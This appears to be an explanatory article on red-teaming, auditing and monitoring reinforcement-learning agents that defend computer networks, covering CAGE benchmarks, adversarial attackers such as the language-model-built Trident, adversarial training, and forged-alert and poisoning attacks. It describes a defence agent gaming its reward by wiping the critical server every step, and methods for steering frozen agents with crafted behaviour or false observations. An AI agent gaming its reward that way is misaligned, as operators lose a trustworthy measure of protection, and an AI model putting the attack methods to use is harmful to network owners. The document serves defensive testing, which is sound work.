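# Testing and monitoring reinforcement-learning agents that defend computer networks

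## Learned network defenders and how they fail

A defence agent is a program that watches a computer network and responds to intrusions, for example by blocking traffic, killing a suspicious process, or wiping a machine and reinstalling it from a clean copy. Many organisations already run simple versions, in which software follows playbooks without human involvement. Playbooks are fixed instructions written by the security team, such as "if this signature appears, isolate that machine". Over the last five years or so, researchers have tried to use reinforcement learning instead, so that the program learns how to respond by trial and error in a simulated network. This approach is appealing because intrusions spread in minutes, skilled defenders are scarce, and a playbook covers only what its writers foresaw.

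The drawback is that such an agent's rules are stored in the weights of a neural network rather than written down. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the field's main benchmark, reports that the part of one well-known agent that picks its actions has 476,167 parameters. Nobody can read those the way an auditor reads a playbook, so anyone who wants to know whether the agent deserves trust has to attack it in simulation, examine its decisions at intervals, or watch it at work.

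### A network of thirteen machines

An example office network has five staff PCs, an enterprise section with three servers and the defender's own machine, and an operational section with four machines, one of them a critical server. At each time step, the agent receives an observation that shows, for each machine, what has just happened on it (nothing, a scan or an exploit) and whether it looks compromised.

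The agent then chooses an action. It can monitor, which means waiting while the traffic logs come in. It can analyse one machine for malware. It can remove an intruder's processes, which fails if the intruder already has administrator rights. It can restore the machine from a clean image, which always evicts the intruder but interrupts anyone using the machine. Or it can place a decoy, a fake service that wastes an intruder's time. With several kinds of decoy, there are ten actions per machine, so the agent has about 130 options at every step. The policy is the learned rule that turns the observation into a probability for each option, for example 0.6 for analysing PC 3, 0.3 for restoring it, and 0.1 spread over everything else. An agent that draws its action from those probabilities can behave differently in two identical situations.

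After each step the simulator returns a number called the reward. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) lists only penalties for this game: 0.1 points for each PC an intruder holds, 1 for each server, 10 for the critical server, and 1 whenever the agent restores a machine. An episode is one run of fixed length, and its return is the sum of its rewards. During training, algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which equals the return when γ = 1.

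Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps, and an intruder takes a PC at step 5, a server at step 10 and the critical server at step 20. If the agent does nothing, it loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 points for the PC, 21 × 1 = 21 for the server and 11 × 10 = 110 for the critical server, for a return of −133.6. If the agent restores the PC at step 8 and the intruder does not come back, it loses 0.3 points for three steps of compromise and 1 for the restore, for a return of −1.3. During training, the agent plays a great many such episodes, and its weights are adjusted so that actions which led to better returns than expected become more likely. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of rounds anywhere from thousands to millions, each starting from a known state. Training happens in simulators because nobody can reset a working office network a million times.

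The agent receives only an observation of the network, never its true state. This partial observability changes which actions are best. Suppose an alert appears on the PC at step 8 and is genuine with probability p. Restoring the PC always loses 1 point. Leaving it alone loses a further 133.3 points if the alert is genuine and nothing if it is false. Between those two choices, restoring is better whenever p is above 1/133.3, or 0.75%, so an agent that maximises its return should restore the PC even if 99 in 100 such alerts are false. This behaviour follows from the small penalty for restoring, even though nobody specified it. Analysing the PC first would lose no points, but it takes a step, during which the intruder may move on.

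In the standard game, as Oesch and colleagues point out, the defender sees every move the attacker makes, so uncertain alerts are an addition. They added their own detection probabilities. The setting they considered realistic gave the defender a 50% chance of noticing a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. Performance depended on these probabilities, and they warn that an agent may fail on a real network where the probabilities differ from those it trained with.

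### The simulators

A simulated network is code that tracks the state of imaginary machines. An emulated network, as the term is used in *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), is a group of virtual machines running real software. Emulation is more realistic than simulation but much slower. Nearly all the evidence about learned defenders comes from simulators, and most of it comes from one family of simulators.

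CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is an open-source simulator used in a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. A defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States runs the contests. Contestants supply a defending (blue) agent, which faces attacking (red) agents supplied by the organisers. The first two challenges concerned a small enterprise network and the third a network of drones (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*).

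CAGE Challenge 2 is the thirteen-machine game described above. Work on it often uses two scripted attackers: B-line, which uses prior knowledge of the network to take the shortest route to the critical server, and Meander, which works through each section of the network before moving to the next. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring. An entry's total is the sum of its rewards over three attackers and three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), and the defender is not told which attacker it faces. Emerson and colleagues rebuilt the code in 2024 and documented faults in the original: invalid actions, an inconsistent reward and information missing from the observations. That work produced MiniCAGE, a cleaned-up version of the same task that later experiments often use instead.

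CAGE Challenge 4 is much larger. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) describe seven zones of 4 to 16 machines each, whose make-up changes randomly between episodes. Five blue agents divide the zones among themselves, and each observes only its own. An eighth network, belonging to a contractor, has no defender, so the attackers always keep a foothold. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases, with different zones mattering more in each. A restore occupies an agent for five steps, a removal for three and an analysis for two.

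The challenge also includes simulated office workers, called green agents, who try to work, open phishing emails and set off false alarms. Most of the penalty comes from work they cannot do and services they cannot reach, so the reward reflects harm done by a careless defender as well as by an intruder. The defending team is also penalized for restoring machines.

CyberWheel is the other open simulator of comparable scale, and its developers include several researchers who also wrote *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*. It does not share CybORG's history, and Rice and colleagues leave open whether it has faults like those they found in CAGE 4.

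### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Two CAGE 4 defenders appear often in the research, largely because their developers released code and trained weights. The teams that placed above KEEP in the contest released neither.

KEEP is King and colleagues' contest entry. Earlier agents represented the network as a fixed list of machines, so adding a machine, or even renumbering the existing ones, could ruin their performance. KEEP represents it as a graph whose nodes are machines, files, open ports and subnets, and whose edges are the links between them. Each layer of its neural network combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a machine's description reflects everything within two links of it. KEEP adds a summary of the whole computer network to that description, then uses the same small set of weights to score every available action on every machine. An extra machine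 therefore adds a few scores but requires no retraining. King and colleagues trained five such agents separately, one for each defender's share of the network.

H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, divides the work by task. At each step, a master rule selects the type of task, such as investigating or recovering a machine, and a sub-policy for that task picks the specific action. Specialists wrote the master rule from established practice, and only the sub-policies are learned. Each sub-policy receives a reduced set of observations, so the one that restores machines receives clear signs of compromise but not every stray alert. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so H-MARL keeps its own record until a recovery action deals with the machine. A variant, H-MARL Meta, learns the master rule as well. The Expert version is easier to inspect than KEEP at the top level, because a person can read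 the master rule, but its sub-policies are no easier to inspect.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a missed attack, in which an intruder holds a machine and the agent does nothing effective about it. CAGE 4's attackers have a slow, stealthy scan that raises an alert only 25% of the time. If the alerts are independent, the probability that an intruder scans four machines this way without raising one is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Remembering old alerts helps only partly. In runs of KEEP under a scripted supervisor, Rice and colleagues found that alerts remembered until the machine was next cleaned covered 52% of the machine-steps on which an intruder was present. An agent can also neglect part of the network. A simpler version of King and colleagues' design, without the summary of the whole network, rarely defended the staff PCs in CAGE 2 because it could not weigh them against the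 servers.

An agent can also produce a false positive by acting on a healthy machine. KEEP does this often. It completes about 77 restores in a CAGE 4 episode. In 45.6% of them, Rice and colleagues found an intruder on the machine one step before the restore finished. The other 42 or so interrupted someone needlessly. KEEP is still far better than chance, since an intruder is present on only 18.9% of the machine-steps in the zones it defends. The example of the thirteen machines suggests why a capable agent might behave this way. When a restore carries a small penalty and a missed intruder a very large one, restoring machines on weak evidence earns a higher return.

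Steering is a failure in which an attacker's behavior leads the agent to choose the wrong response. One of the two top entries in CAGE 2, from Cardiff University, combined an expert policy for the B-line attacker, another for the Meander attacker, and a rule for guessing which one was present. King and colleagues changed the attackers only by making them do nothing with probability one half at each turn. The Cardiff agent responded to the slowed Meander with its B-line expert, and in the worst case its score became 1,982% worse. These attackers were not designed to deceive the agent, but an intruder who knew about the guessing rule could idle on purpose. An attacker could also steer the agent more directly by forging alerts.

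Finally, an agent can earn reward without protecting the network. *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a policy that keeps intruders out by locking every account, which also locks out employees. Something similar is possible in the thirteen-machine game. If the agent restores the critical server at all 30 steps, and each wipe undoes the intruder's latest attempt, the restores subtract 30 points and the lost PC and server subtract 23.6, for a return of −53.6. That is far better than −133.6, even though the critical server spends the whole episode being reinstalled. CAGE 4 partly addresses this by simulating workers and subtracting points when they cannot reach a service. The problem is common. McFadden and colleagues judged that 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed had modelled the security task incorrectly,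 and that another 6 had smaller errors of the same sort.

These failures can produce the same return. In the thirteen-machine game, a loss of 10 points may mean that an intruder held the critical server for one step, that the agent wiped ten healthy machines, or that one PC stayed compromised for a hundred steps of a long episode. An operator would want to respond differently to each.

### How far deployment has gone

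Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Earlier accounts are consistent with this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute interviewed 23 officials, researchers and practitioners and concluded that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such agents "are still not used in practice". A company could run one privately and publish nothing, so these accounts show only that people well placed to hear of a deployment had not heard of one.

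Playbooks already isolate and reimage machines every day without human approval, and a learned agent would replace them or work beside them. The main obstacle is moving the agent from a simulator to a real network. In CybORG, a "restore" is one line in a log, but on a real network somebody has to translate it into commands that work on particular equipment. CASTLE, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, asks its contractors to show their agents working inside an actual network, and plans to use a section of an existing one for the tests. Oesch and colleagues caution that success there would not make it trivial to move the agent to another organisation.

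### Three ways to check an agent

Attack tests, policy audits and live monitoring cover different things at different times, using very different information about what was really happening on the network.

| Method | What it examines | When | Knowledge of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack test | How the agent, with its weights frozen, behaves against a simulated attacker | Before release, and again after retraining or a change to the network | Complete within the simulation, which tracks every machine |
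| Policy audit | The policy and its logged decisions, set against a written account of what it should do | At intervals | Partial: the logs, and whatever investigators have since established |
| Live monitoring | The observations and actions of the running agent | Continuously | Very little at the time; confirmation may come days later or never |

Suppose an agent wipes a mail server. In an attack test, the tester can look up whether an intruder was on the server at that step, provided the test recorded it. CAGE 4's standard evaluation script does not, so Rice and colleagues had to build their own recorder. The answer is certain, but it concerns a simulated server and an attacker that someone anticipated and programmed. An auditor with the logs of a real network can ask whether the agent had evidence against the server, whether it usually analyses before it wipes, and whether its owners meant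 it to act on mail servers during working hours. The auditor may or may not also have a forensic report on the server.

Someone monitoring the live agent can see the alerts, the agent's actions and when they happened. From these, they can notice that the agent has wiped four servers this morning when it normally wipes one a week, but they can't tell whether the agent is malfunctioning or the network is under attack.

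CSET and the Alan Turing Institute drew similar requirements from their interviews. Auditability means that the system logs its decisions and the reasons for them so that people can review them afterwards. Observability means that operators get enough data, soon enough, to know what is going on. Directability, a separate requirement, means that operators can redirect the agent or shut it down. Without it, an operator who sees the agent wiping one server after another cannot stop it.

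## Simulated attacks: fixed, varied and adaptive attackers

In an attack test, the tester freezes the defence agent's weights before a simulated attack, so that the agent learns nothing from the attack and behaves as it would after release. Security teams call such simulated attacks red-teaming. A red team testing an automated response system has to examine both what the intruder achieves and what the agent does to its own network, because an attacker can also do harm by provoking many needless restores.

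### What the test asks

Write π for the frozen policy and α for an attacker, meaning a program that decides what the intruder does next. The expected return of the pair is

V(π, α) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁],

where T is the length of the episode. The expectation averages over everything random in the simulation, including the network's layout, the behaviour of its users, the success of each exploit and the agent's own draws from its action probabilities. In practice, testers run a few hundred episodes and take the mean.

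The tester then chooses a class A of attackers and asks for the worst result within it:

W(π, A) = the minimum of V(π, α) over all α in A.

W depends on which attackers the class includes. The class might be two particular scripts, or every program that uses the simulator's attack actions without reading its hidden state. Adding attackers to the class can only lower W or leave it unchanged.

Any single attacker in the class gives an upper bound on W. If one attacker drives an agent's return down to −800, then the agent's worst case is −800 or lower. A search that finds nothing worse leaves the bound where it was, and says nothing about how far below it the true minimum lies. To establish a lower bound, the tester would have to run every attacker in the class or prove something about all of them. That is easy with ten scripts and hopeless with all possible programs. (Because scores are noisy,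 the lowest of many results is often partly bad luck, so a careful tester reruns the worst attacker on fresh episodes.)

A low return can also mean that the attacker would have beaten any defender. Running a better-informed defender against the same attacker helps, because the difference between the two defenders' returns is the part of the loss that was avoidable.

### Fixed attackers

*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker in most cyber-defence simulators as "unintelligent and part of the environment dynamics". This attacker follows the same rules whichever defender it faces.

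The first CAGE challenge used fixed attackers on an early version of the thirteen-machine network. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the winning agent. The organisers scored it against three attackers at three episode lengths, with 1,000 episodes for each combination. Against the B-line attacker, the agent averaged −2.83, −3.56 and −8.09 over episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Against Meander, it averaged −2.66, −3.22 and −4.58 at the same lengths. The third attacker takes no action, and the agent scored 0 against it at every length.

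The mean score across the nine settings is −2.77, and the worst is −8.09. The three settings with a sleeping attacker account for much of the gap, and without them the mean is −4.16. They check that the agent leaves a healthy network alone, but an agent that never acts would also score 0 in them. Longer episodes also leave more time to lose points. Per step, B-line did slightly more damage in the 30-step episodes (0.094 points) than in the 100-step ones (0.081).

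An average score of −8.09 doesn't establish Foley and Highnam's conclusion that, on average, the intruder never compromised the operational server. They reason that disrupting the server subtracts 10 points at every step, but the average could be −8.09 even if the intruder disrupted it for a single step in each of 80 episodes out of 100, provided that the agent lost almost nothing otherwise. Anyone who needs to know whether the server went down has to count the episodes in which it did.

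The winning agent contains two experts, one trained only against B-line and the other only against Meander. A learned controller picks one of them at each step. Foley and Highnam also tested the parts separately:

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line expert | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 | −61.05 |
| Meander expert | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 | −38.52 |
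| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 | −11.01 |
| Random choice of expert | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 | −41.68 |

Each expert does well against the attacker it trained with but loses more than five times as many points against the other. A tester who ran each expert only against its training attacker would have seen scores of −10.80 and −7.06 and concluded that both were sound. The controller almost eliminates this weakness, scoring about as well as a version that is given the attacker's identity.

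The repair covers only the two attackers in the table, B-line and Meander. The controller works by recognising them, and the Cardiff agent from CAGE 2, which had a similar design, performed very badly when the only change to these attackers was that they idled at random. The controller's measured minimum for the class of these two attackers is −11.01, but its minimum for a class that also includes slower versions of them can't be inferred from that figure.

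### Varied attackers

Changing the settings of an existing script is an easy way to enlarge the class. CAGE 4's stock attacker is well suited to this. For each machine it has discovered, it records how far the intrusion has progressed, from knowing the machine exists to holding administrator rights. It picks one of these machines at random and draws its next action from a table of probabilities for that machine's stage.

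Rice and colleagues configured a new version of this attacker by hand and named it Wrecker. It has the same actions as the stock attacker but moves more quickly from a first foothold to full control. It also returns more often to machines it already controls, where it concentrates on the actions that harm services directly. Against the stock attacker, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert −136.43 over 100 episodes. Against Wrecker, on the same network layouts, they scored −1,115.65 and −842.76, losses about six times as large.

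Persistence lowered KEEP's score much more than speed did. When the attacker moved faster but still picked its machines at random, KEEP scored −316.62, a further loss of 129 points. Rice and colleagues then gave increasing priority to machines the attacker fully controlled. KEEP scored −325 when this priority had 4% of the weight in the choice of target, −539 at 16%, −773 at 32%, and −1,116 at 64%, the weight Wrecker uses. Added in that order, speed accounts for 129 of the 928 points lost and persistence for the other 799.

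This suggests that KEEP copes fairly well with a fast-moving intruder but leaves some compromised machines alone for too long. The stock attacker seldom exploits this weakness, because it moves on to explore elsewhere. The contest score therefore reflects the attacker's poor choice of targets as well as KEEP's skill.

Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could read the simulator's true state, which no real defender can do, and order extra restores whenever an agent was free. KEEP's score against Wrecker rose to −327.54. The ordinary restore action can therefore contain most of Wrecker's damage if the defender knows where to use it.

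Varying an attacker can make it less dangerous. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other hand-written variants of the stock attacker, and seven of them did less damage than the original. Six of the eight concentrate on one part of the network and leave the rest alone. KEEP's scores ranged from −98.52 to −205.66, with a mean of −129.45. A tester who had only these eight and reported the mean would have concluded that KEEP was safer than its contest score implied. The minimum, −205.66, would have been a valid but very loose bound on KEEP's worst-case score, since the same weights score −1,115.65 against Wrecker.

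### Attackers trained against one defender

An adaptive attacker's behaviour is chosen or trained against a particular defender. Training such an attacker is straightforward because the defender is frozen, which makes it part of the attacker's environment, like the network itself. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which it earns reward by lowering V(π, α). The contest would be hard to analyse if the attacker and defender were both learning.

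Before the method was used in network defence, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) applied it in *Adversarial Policies* to simulated physical games, such as one in which a humanoid figure tries to run past a blocker. They trained new opponents against skilled players that were no longer learning, using less than 3% as many training steps as those players had needed. The new blockers often won by falling to the ground in odd postures instead of blocking. The runner, which had never seen an opponent behave like that, lost its balance. The runner did better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so the attack worked through the runner's observations rather than by physical obstruction.

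Go provided a harder test, because the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, running at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged despite its overall strength, a weakness that ordinary opponents had almost never exposed. Human players later learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help.

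### Trident

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to network defence. Its three-part attacker, built from language models, writes a complete attack program before the episode starts instead of choosing each move in turn.

A summariser reads the log of an earlier episode and condenses it into a short text, keeping important events, such as a successful exploit, and a sample of the many failures. A planner reads the summary and proposes a strategy. A coder turns the strategy into a Python program, with up to three attempts to fix errors, and the program runs against the frozen defender for an episode. The planner, a model with 7 billion parameters (small by current standards), is trained, while the other two parts keep their original weights.

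The log of the new episode determines the planner's reward. Leaving out special cases, the formula is

R = Σ qₑnₑ + (ρ/T) Σ nₑ − Σ sₑmₑ.

Here nₑ is the number of successes of each type and qₑ is their weight, while mₑ and sₑ are the number and weight of each type of failure. The middle term, with ρ = 2, is a bonus for more successes per step. In CAGE 4, disrupting a service earns 0.2, taking administrator rights 0.3, gaining a foothold 0.1 and scanning 0.05, and a failed exploit loses 0.1. Suppose that in 500 steps an attack program disrupts services 60 times, takes administrator rights 40 times, gains 50 footholds, completes 200 scans and fails at 80 exploits. The weighted successes come to 12 + 12 + 5 + 10 = 39, the bonus adds 2 × 350/500 = 1.4, and the failures subtract 8, for a reward of 32.4. A program that will not run receives a fixed penalty, and one that tries to read the simulator's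 hidden state loses 10 points for each attempt.

The planner writes eight strategies for each summary. A strategy's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the eight rewards average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, a strategy with a reward of 30 has an advantage of 2 and one with a reward of 15 has an advantage of −1. Training then makes the first strategy more likely and the second less likely.

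The attacker's reward is a proxy for the defender's return, which is what the tester cares about. The proxy works well in CAGE 4, where the correlation between the two across episodes was between −0.87 and −0.94, depending on the defender. It worked less well in CyberWheel, where both sides earn reward when the attacker hits a decoy server. In an early configuration, the attacker hit decoys repeatedly and both sides' rewards rose together. Masukawa and colleagues had to add a penalty for touching decoys before the attack could test the defender.

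A separate attacker was trained for each of five frozen defenders. Four of the defenders play CAGE 4. GNN is KEEP's design, retrained from the published code, so its results do not strictly apply to KEEP's released weights. HMARL3 and HMARL4 are H-MARL agents, and HMARL3's score against the default attacker matches H-MARL Expert's. MARL is a team of five simpler agents, each trained on its own observations. The fifth defender plays CyberWheel on a network of 15 machines.

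The comparison attackers include each simulator's default script and an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which chooses one action at a time. The CAGE 4 figures are means over three runs of 500 episodes, and the CyberWheel figures are means over three runs of 188 episodes. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

| Defender | Default attacker | Ordinary RL attacker | Trident | Points lost to Trident | Loss as a percentage |
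|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN (KEEP retrained) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

Three further comparisons replaced the trained planner with an untrained one: the same 7-billion-parameter model, that model with an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The plain untrained model was the most damaging of these in CAGE 4. Against HMARL3, it lowered the defender's score by 465 points, compared with 717 for Trident. Against the retrained KEEP, it lowered the score by 296 points, compared with 1,881 for Trident, so training accounted for most of Trident's effect there. GPT-4o did worse than the small model, which Masukawa and colleagues attribute to having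 developed their prompts around the small one. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current large model could do with prompts written for it.

### What the percentages hide

For Trident, the average degradation across the four CAGE 4 defenders is 628%. Each defender's percentage is its extra loss divided by the size of its original score, so the same extra loss produces a larger percentage for a defender that started with a better score, closer to zero.

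Percentage losses can mislead because they depend on the starting score. HMARL3 starts at −133 and loses 717 points, or 541%. HMARL4 starts at −941 and loses 1,301 points, or only 138%. HMARL4 therefore has the smallest percentage loss of the four defenders, although it loses nearly twice as many points as HMARL3 and finishes with the lowest score. Adding up the four defenders' scores before and after the attack and comparing the totals gives a degradation of 376% rather than 628%, using the same measurements.

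Another problem with the CyberWheel figure is that the 99% drop does not measure how much of the network the attacker destroyed. The defender there earns positive reward when the attacker falls for a decoy, and Trident's attacker learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, which are a sign that it may be fake. The fall in reward from 4,575 to 36 therefore largely reflects decoys that stopped working, which is useful to know about a defender that depends on deception.

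Returns in points are better, though even they combine very different kinds of harm. A September 2026 red-team evaluation by Shaikh and colleagues, which Rice and colleagues review, instead of rewards reports how often the attacker disrupted operations or compromised machines, and how often the defender detected it, over 200 episodes per configuration. An operator can act on such figures without knowing how many points the simulator assigns to each kind of harm.

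### How far the bounds reach

The attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning is an example of a failed search. Against it, HMARL4 scored −315, which is 626 points better than its score against the default script. A tester who had run only this attacker would have thought HMARL4 fairly robust. The attacker had trained for 4 million simulated steps, compared with 1.2 million for Trident. Its design may partly explain the failure, since it used a small neural network and could choose impossible actions, each of which left it idle for a step. Rice and colleagues point out another problem for learned attackers in CAGE 4, where an exploit takes four steps and the simulator silently discards any action submitted before the previous one has finished.

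In CyberWheel, though, the same kind of attacker did better than Trident. The defender scored −66 against that attacker and 36 against Trident. A tester should keep each defender's lowest score, whichever attacker produced it. That means using the Trident result for HMARL4 and the simpler method's result for the CyberWheel defender.

HMARL3 has a tighter bound than its entry in the table. In a side experiment, Masukawa and colleagues removed the coder's chance to repair its errors and trained three attackers against HMARL3. Two finished at −646 and −741, and the third at −1,358. They treat the third as an outlier and prefer the full system, because its three runs all landed within seven points of −850. That preference makes sense for judging a training method, but the outlier matters most for judging the defender, because it shows that an attacker can lower HMARL3's score to about 500 points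 below the headline figure.

Wrecker's single run took H-MARL Expert to −843, and six runs averaged −883, which is no better for the defender than Trident's −850. Rice and colleagues borrowed Trident's way of adjusting the stock attacker, but they needed no training and no language model. For H-MARL Expert, an afternoon of informed guessing revealed about as much as a trained attacker's average run. Against KEEP, Trident drove the score much lower than Wrecker did, to −2,084 compared with −1,116, although the two attackers faced different KEEP weights.

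All these attackers come from a narrow class. In CAGE 4, Trident rewrites only the stock attacker's table of probabilities, its priorities among machines and its handling of new observations. In CyberWheel, it rewrites only how the attacker chooses its next target. Trident can't invent new types of action, and it can't coordinate intruders with different roles because every attacking agent runs the same program. None of these experiments can rule out a much more damaging attacker outside this class.

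### The objection that simulated attackers know too much

A security manager might object that the −2,084 result comes from a threat that will never appear, because no real intruder behaves like this. Trident's attacker practises for 1.2 million steps, or 2,400 complete episodes, against an exact copy of the defender. It can fail any number of times and receives a score after every attempt. A real intruder has only one network to attack and may lose access after one mistake.

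The attacker has less information than the objection assumes, which partly answers it. Trident's programs see what the intruder's own actions reveal, and the training penalises attempts to look at hidden information, such as which services are decoys. The attacker's practice is unrealistic, but an attacker would not need it against some defenders. Wrecker, which had no training, multiplied the losses of both KEEP and H-MARL by six. The untrained planner inflicted almost two-thirds as much damage on HMARL3 as Trident did.

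Practicing against a learned defender may also be easier than it sounds. Anybody can download the weights of KEEP and H-MARL Expert. If a company sold a learned defender to thousands of customers, an attacker could buy it too and rehearse on a private copy. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, because such secrets leak and are then hard to replace.

The objection still applies to using V(π, α) for a trained attacker as a forecast of next year's losses, because it is a bound on the worst case. Somebody choosing between two defenders should also care how they perform against common, unsophisticated intruders. Simulated attackers are also weaker than real ones in some ways, since they can only use the actions that the simulator's programmers included. CyberWheel, which simulates both the attacks and the machines, narrows that gap somewhat by tying its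 attack actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use, and to Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that security teams already run on their own systems.

### Training against stronger attackers

The natural response to a damaging attack is to train the defender against it. Researchers call this adversarial training, and its goal is a policy with the highest possible worst case:

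maximise over π the minimum over α in A of V(π, α).

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of realistic size, so people train an attacker against the current defender, train the defender against that attacker, and repeat.

Training against more attackers does help an agent defend against those attackers, as it did for Foley and Highnam's controller, which trained against both B-line and Meander. In another example, *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* (2025) trains agents in CybORG first against one attacker and then against several, and adds a step in which the agent imitates its own most successful episodes. With several attackers, adding that step reportedly raised reward by about 18% over reinforcement learning alone. CybORG's two standard attackers are again B-line and Meander, so the gain is little evidence of how the agents would perform against an attacker designed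 after training.

The direct evidence on KEEP is less encouraging. Rice and colleagues continued training its released weights against Wrecker three times, each with a different random seed. Averaged over three evaluations, the three versions improved by 72.4, 109.3 and 25.5 points against Wrecker. KEEP had lost 928 points when the attacker changed from the stock one to Wrecker, so the training recovered between 3% and 12% of that loss. When a milder version of Wrecker was used for both training and evaluation, one version improved by 69.8 points and the other two got worse by 52.1 and 124.2. These runs used the original learning rates, and a different training schedule might do better, but they show that adding a strong attacker to the training does not guarantee a stronger defender.

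If the training works, it produces a new policy, and the bounds from the earlier tests apply only to the old one. The tester has to rerun the old attackers, including the mild ones and the one that only sleeps, because an agent that has learned to defend against Wrecker may now restore healthy machines in response to minor alerts. The tester also has to train a new attacker from scratch against the new policy, because replaying the old attack shows only that the defender has learned to stop that attack.

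In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend a Go program: training on positions taken from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these protected the program against attacks it had already met, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, so there is little reason to expect network defence to be easier.

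In simple alternation, the defender trains only against the latest attacker, so it can forget how to handle earlier ones, and the two sides may cycle through the same strategies. A common remedy is to keep every attacker found so far and train the defender against a mixture of them. Each round adds a new attacker trained against the latest defender, and the process stops when a new attacker can no longer lower the defender's score. It can stop too early if the search misses stronger attackers. Against HMARL4, a search that used the ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker would have stopped in the first round, because that attacker did less damage (a score of −315) than the default script (−941). The search would have missed the attack that lowers the score to −2,242.

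The attacker also needs less training than the defender, at least in simulation. Masukawa and colleagues report that the retrained KEEP needed 500,000 episodes of training, while the attacker that lowered its score to −2,084 needed 2,400. Episode counts leave out some of the attacker's computing, since Trident also has to run three language models on expensive hardware. Even so, anyone who repairs a defender by retraining it should expect an attacker to need far fewer episodes to find the next weakness than the retraining took.

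## Attacks on what the defender sees and learns from

A real intruder might falsify the agent's observations or interfere with its training. The attackers in the previous section did neither. The agent's observations were incomplete but not falsified, and the attackers won by playing the simulated game better.

Suppose an agent wipes a healthy mail server because of an alert. The intruder may have inserted a false alert into the data the agent reads, which is called an observation attack. Or the intruder may have tampered months earlier with the data the agent learned from, so that the agent now responds badly to accurate data, which is called poisoning. The intruder may also have probed the server only to set off a real alert, expecting the agent to wipe the server in response. This is called deceptive behaviour, and it involves no false data.

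These attacks need different remedies, though people often confuse them because they all end in a needless restore. Protecting logs from tampering prevents forged alerts but does nothing about real probes. Retraining on clean data can repair a poisoned policy, but the new policy may still act on forged logs.

### Acting on a false picture

The formal model of an observation attack separates the state of the network from the data that reaches the agent. At each step the network is in state s, and its sensors produce the observation o(s). The attacker replaces this with an observation õ from an allowed set B(s), which includes o(s) because the attacker can always leave the data alone. The agent draws its action a from π(a | õ), but the network's next state depends on s and a, so hiding or forging an alert doesn't by itself change whether an intruder is on the machine.

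For a frozen agent that acts on its current observation, the worst expected return from state s is

W_B(s) = the minimum over õ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | õ) [r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W_B(s′)],

where r is the reward, P is the probability of each next state, and W_B is zero once the episode has ended. Researchers call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker faces the same sort of problem as an attacker trained against a frozen defender, except that its moves are false observations. The intruder's own behaviour stays fixed, so any extra loss comes from the tampering. The result is a worst case, which assumes that the attacker knows both the true state and the policy.

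### One forged alert on three machines

In this example, a network has a staff PC, a web server and a critical database, and an episode lasts five steps. As in the thirteen-machine game, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step the intruder holds the PC, 10 for each step it holds the database, and 1 for each restore. The agent restores the most valuable machine that shows an alert, and waits if there are no alerts. The intruder starts on the PC and, unless evicted, moves to the database at the end of the first step and stays there. It can tamper with the agent's data only while it holds a machine.

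With unaltered data, only the PC shows an alert at step 1. The agent restores the PC and gets a return of −0.1 − 1 = −1.1.

If the attacker can add one false alert per step but cannot hide a true one, it forges an alert on the web server at step 1. The agent restores the healthy web server, and the intruder moves from the PC to the database. At step 2 the database shows a true alert that no forged alert can outrank, so the agent restores the database. The return is −1.1 − 11 = −12.1.

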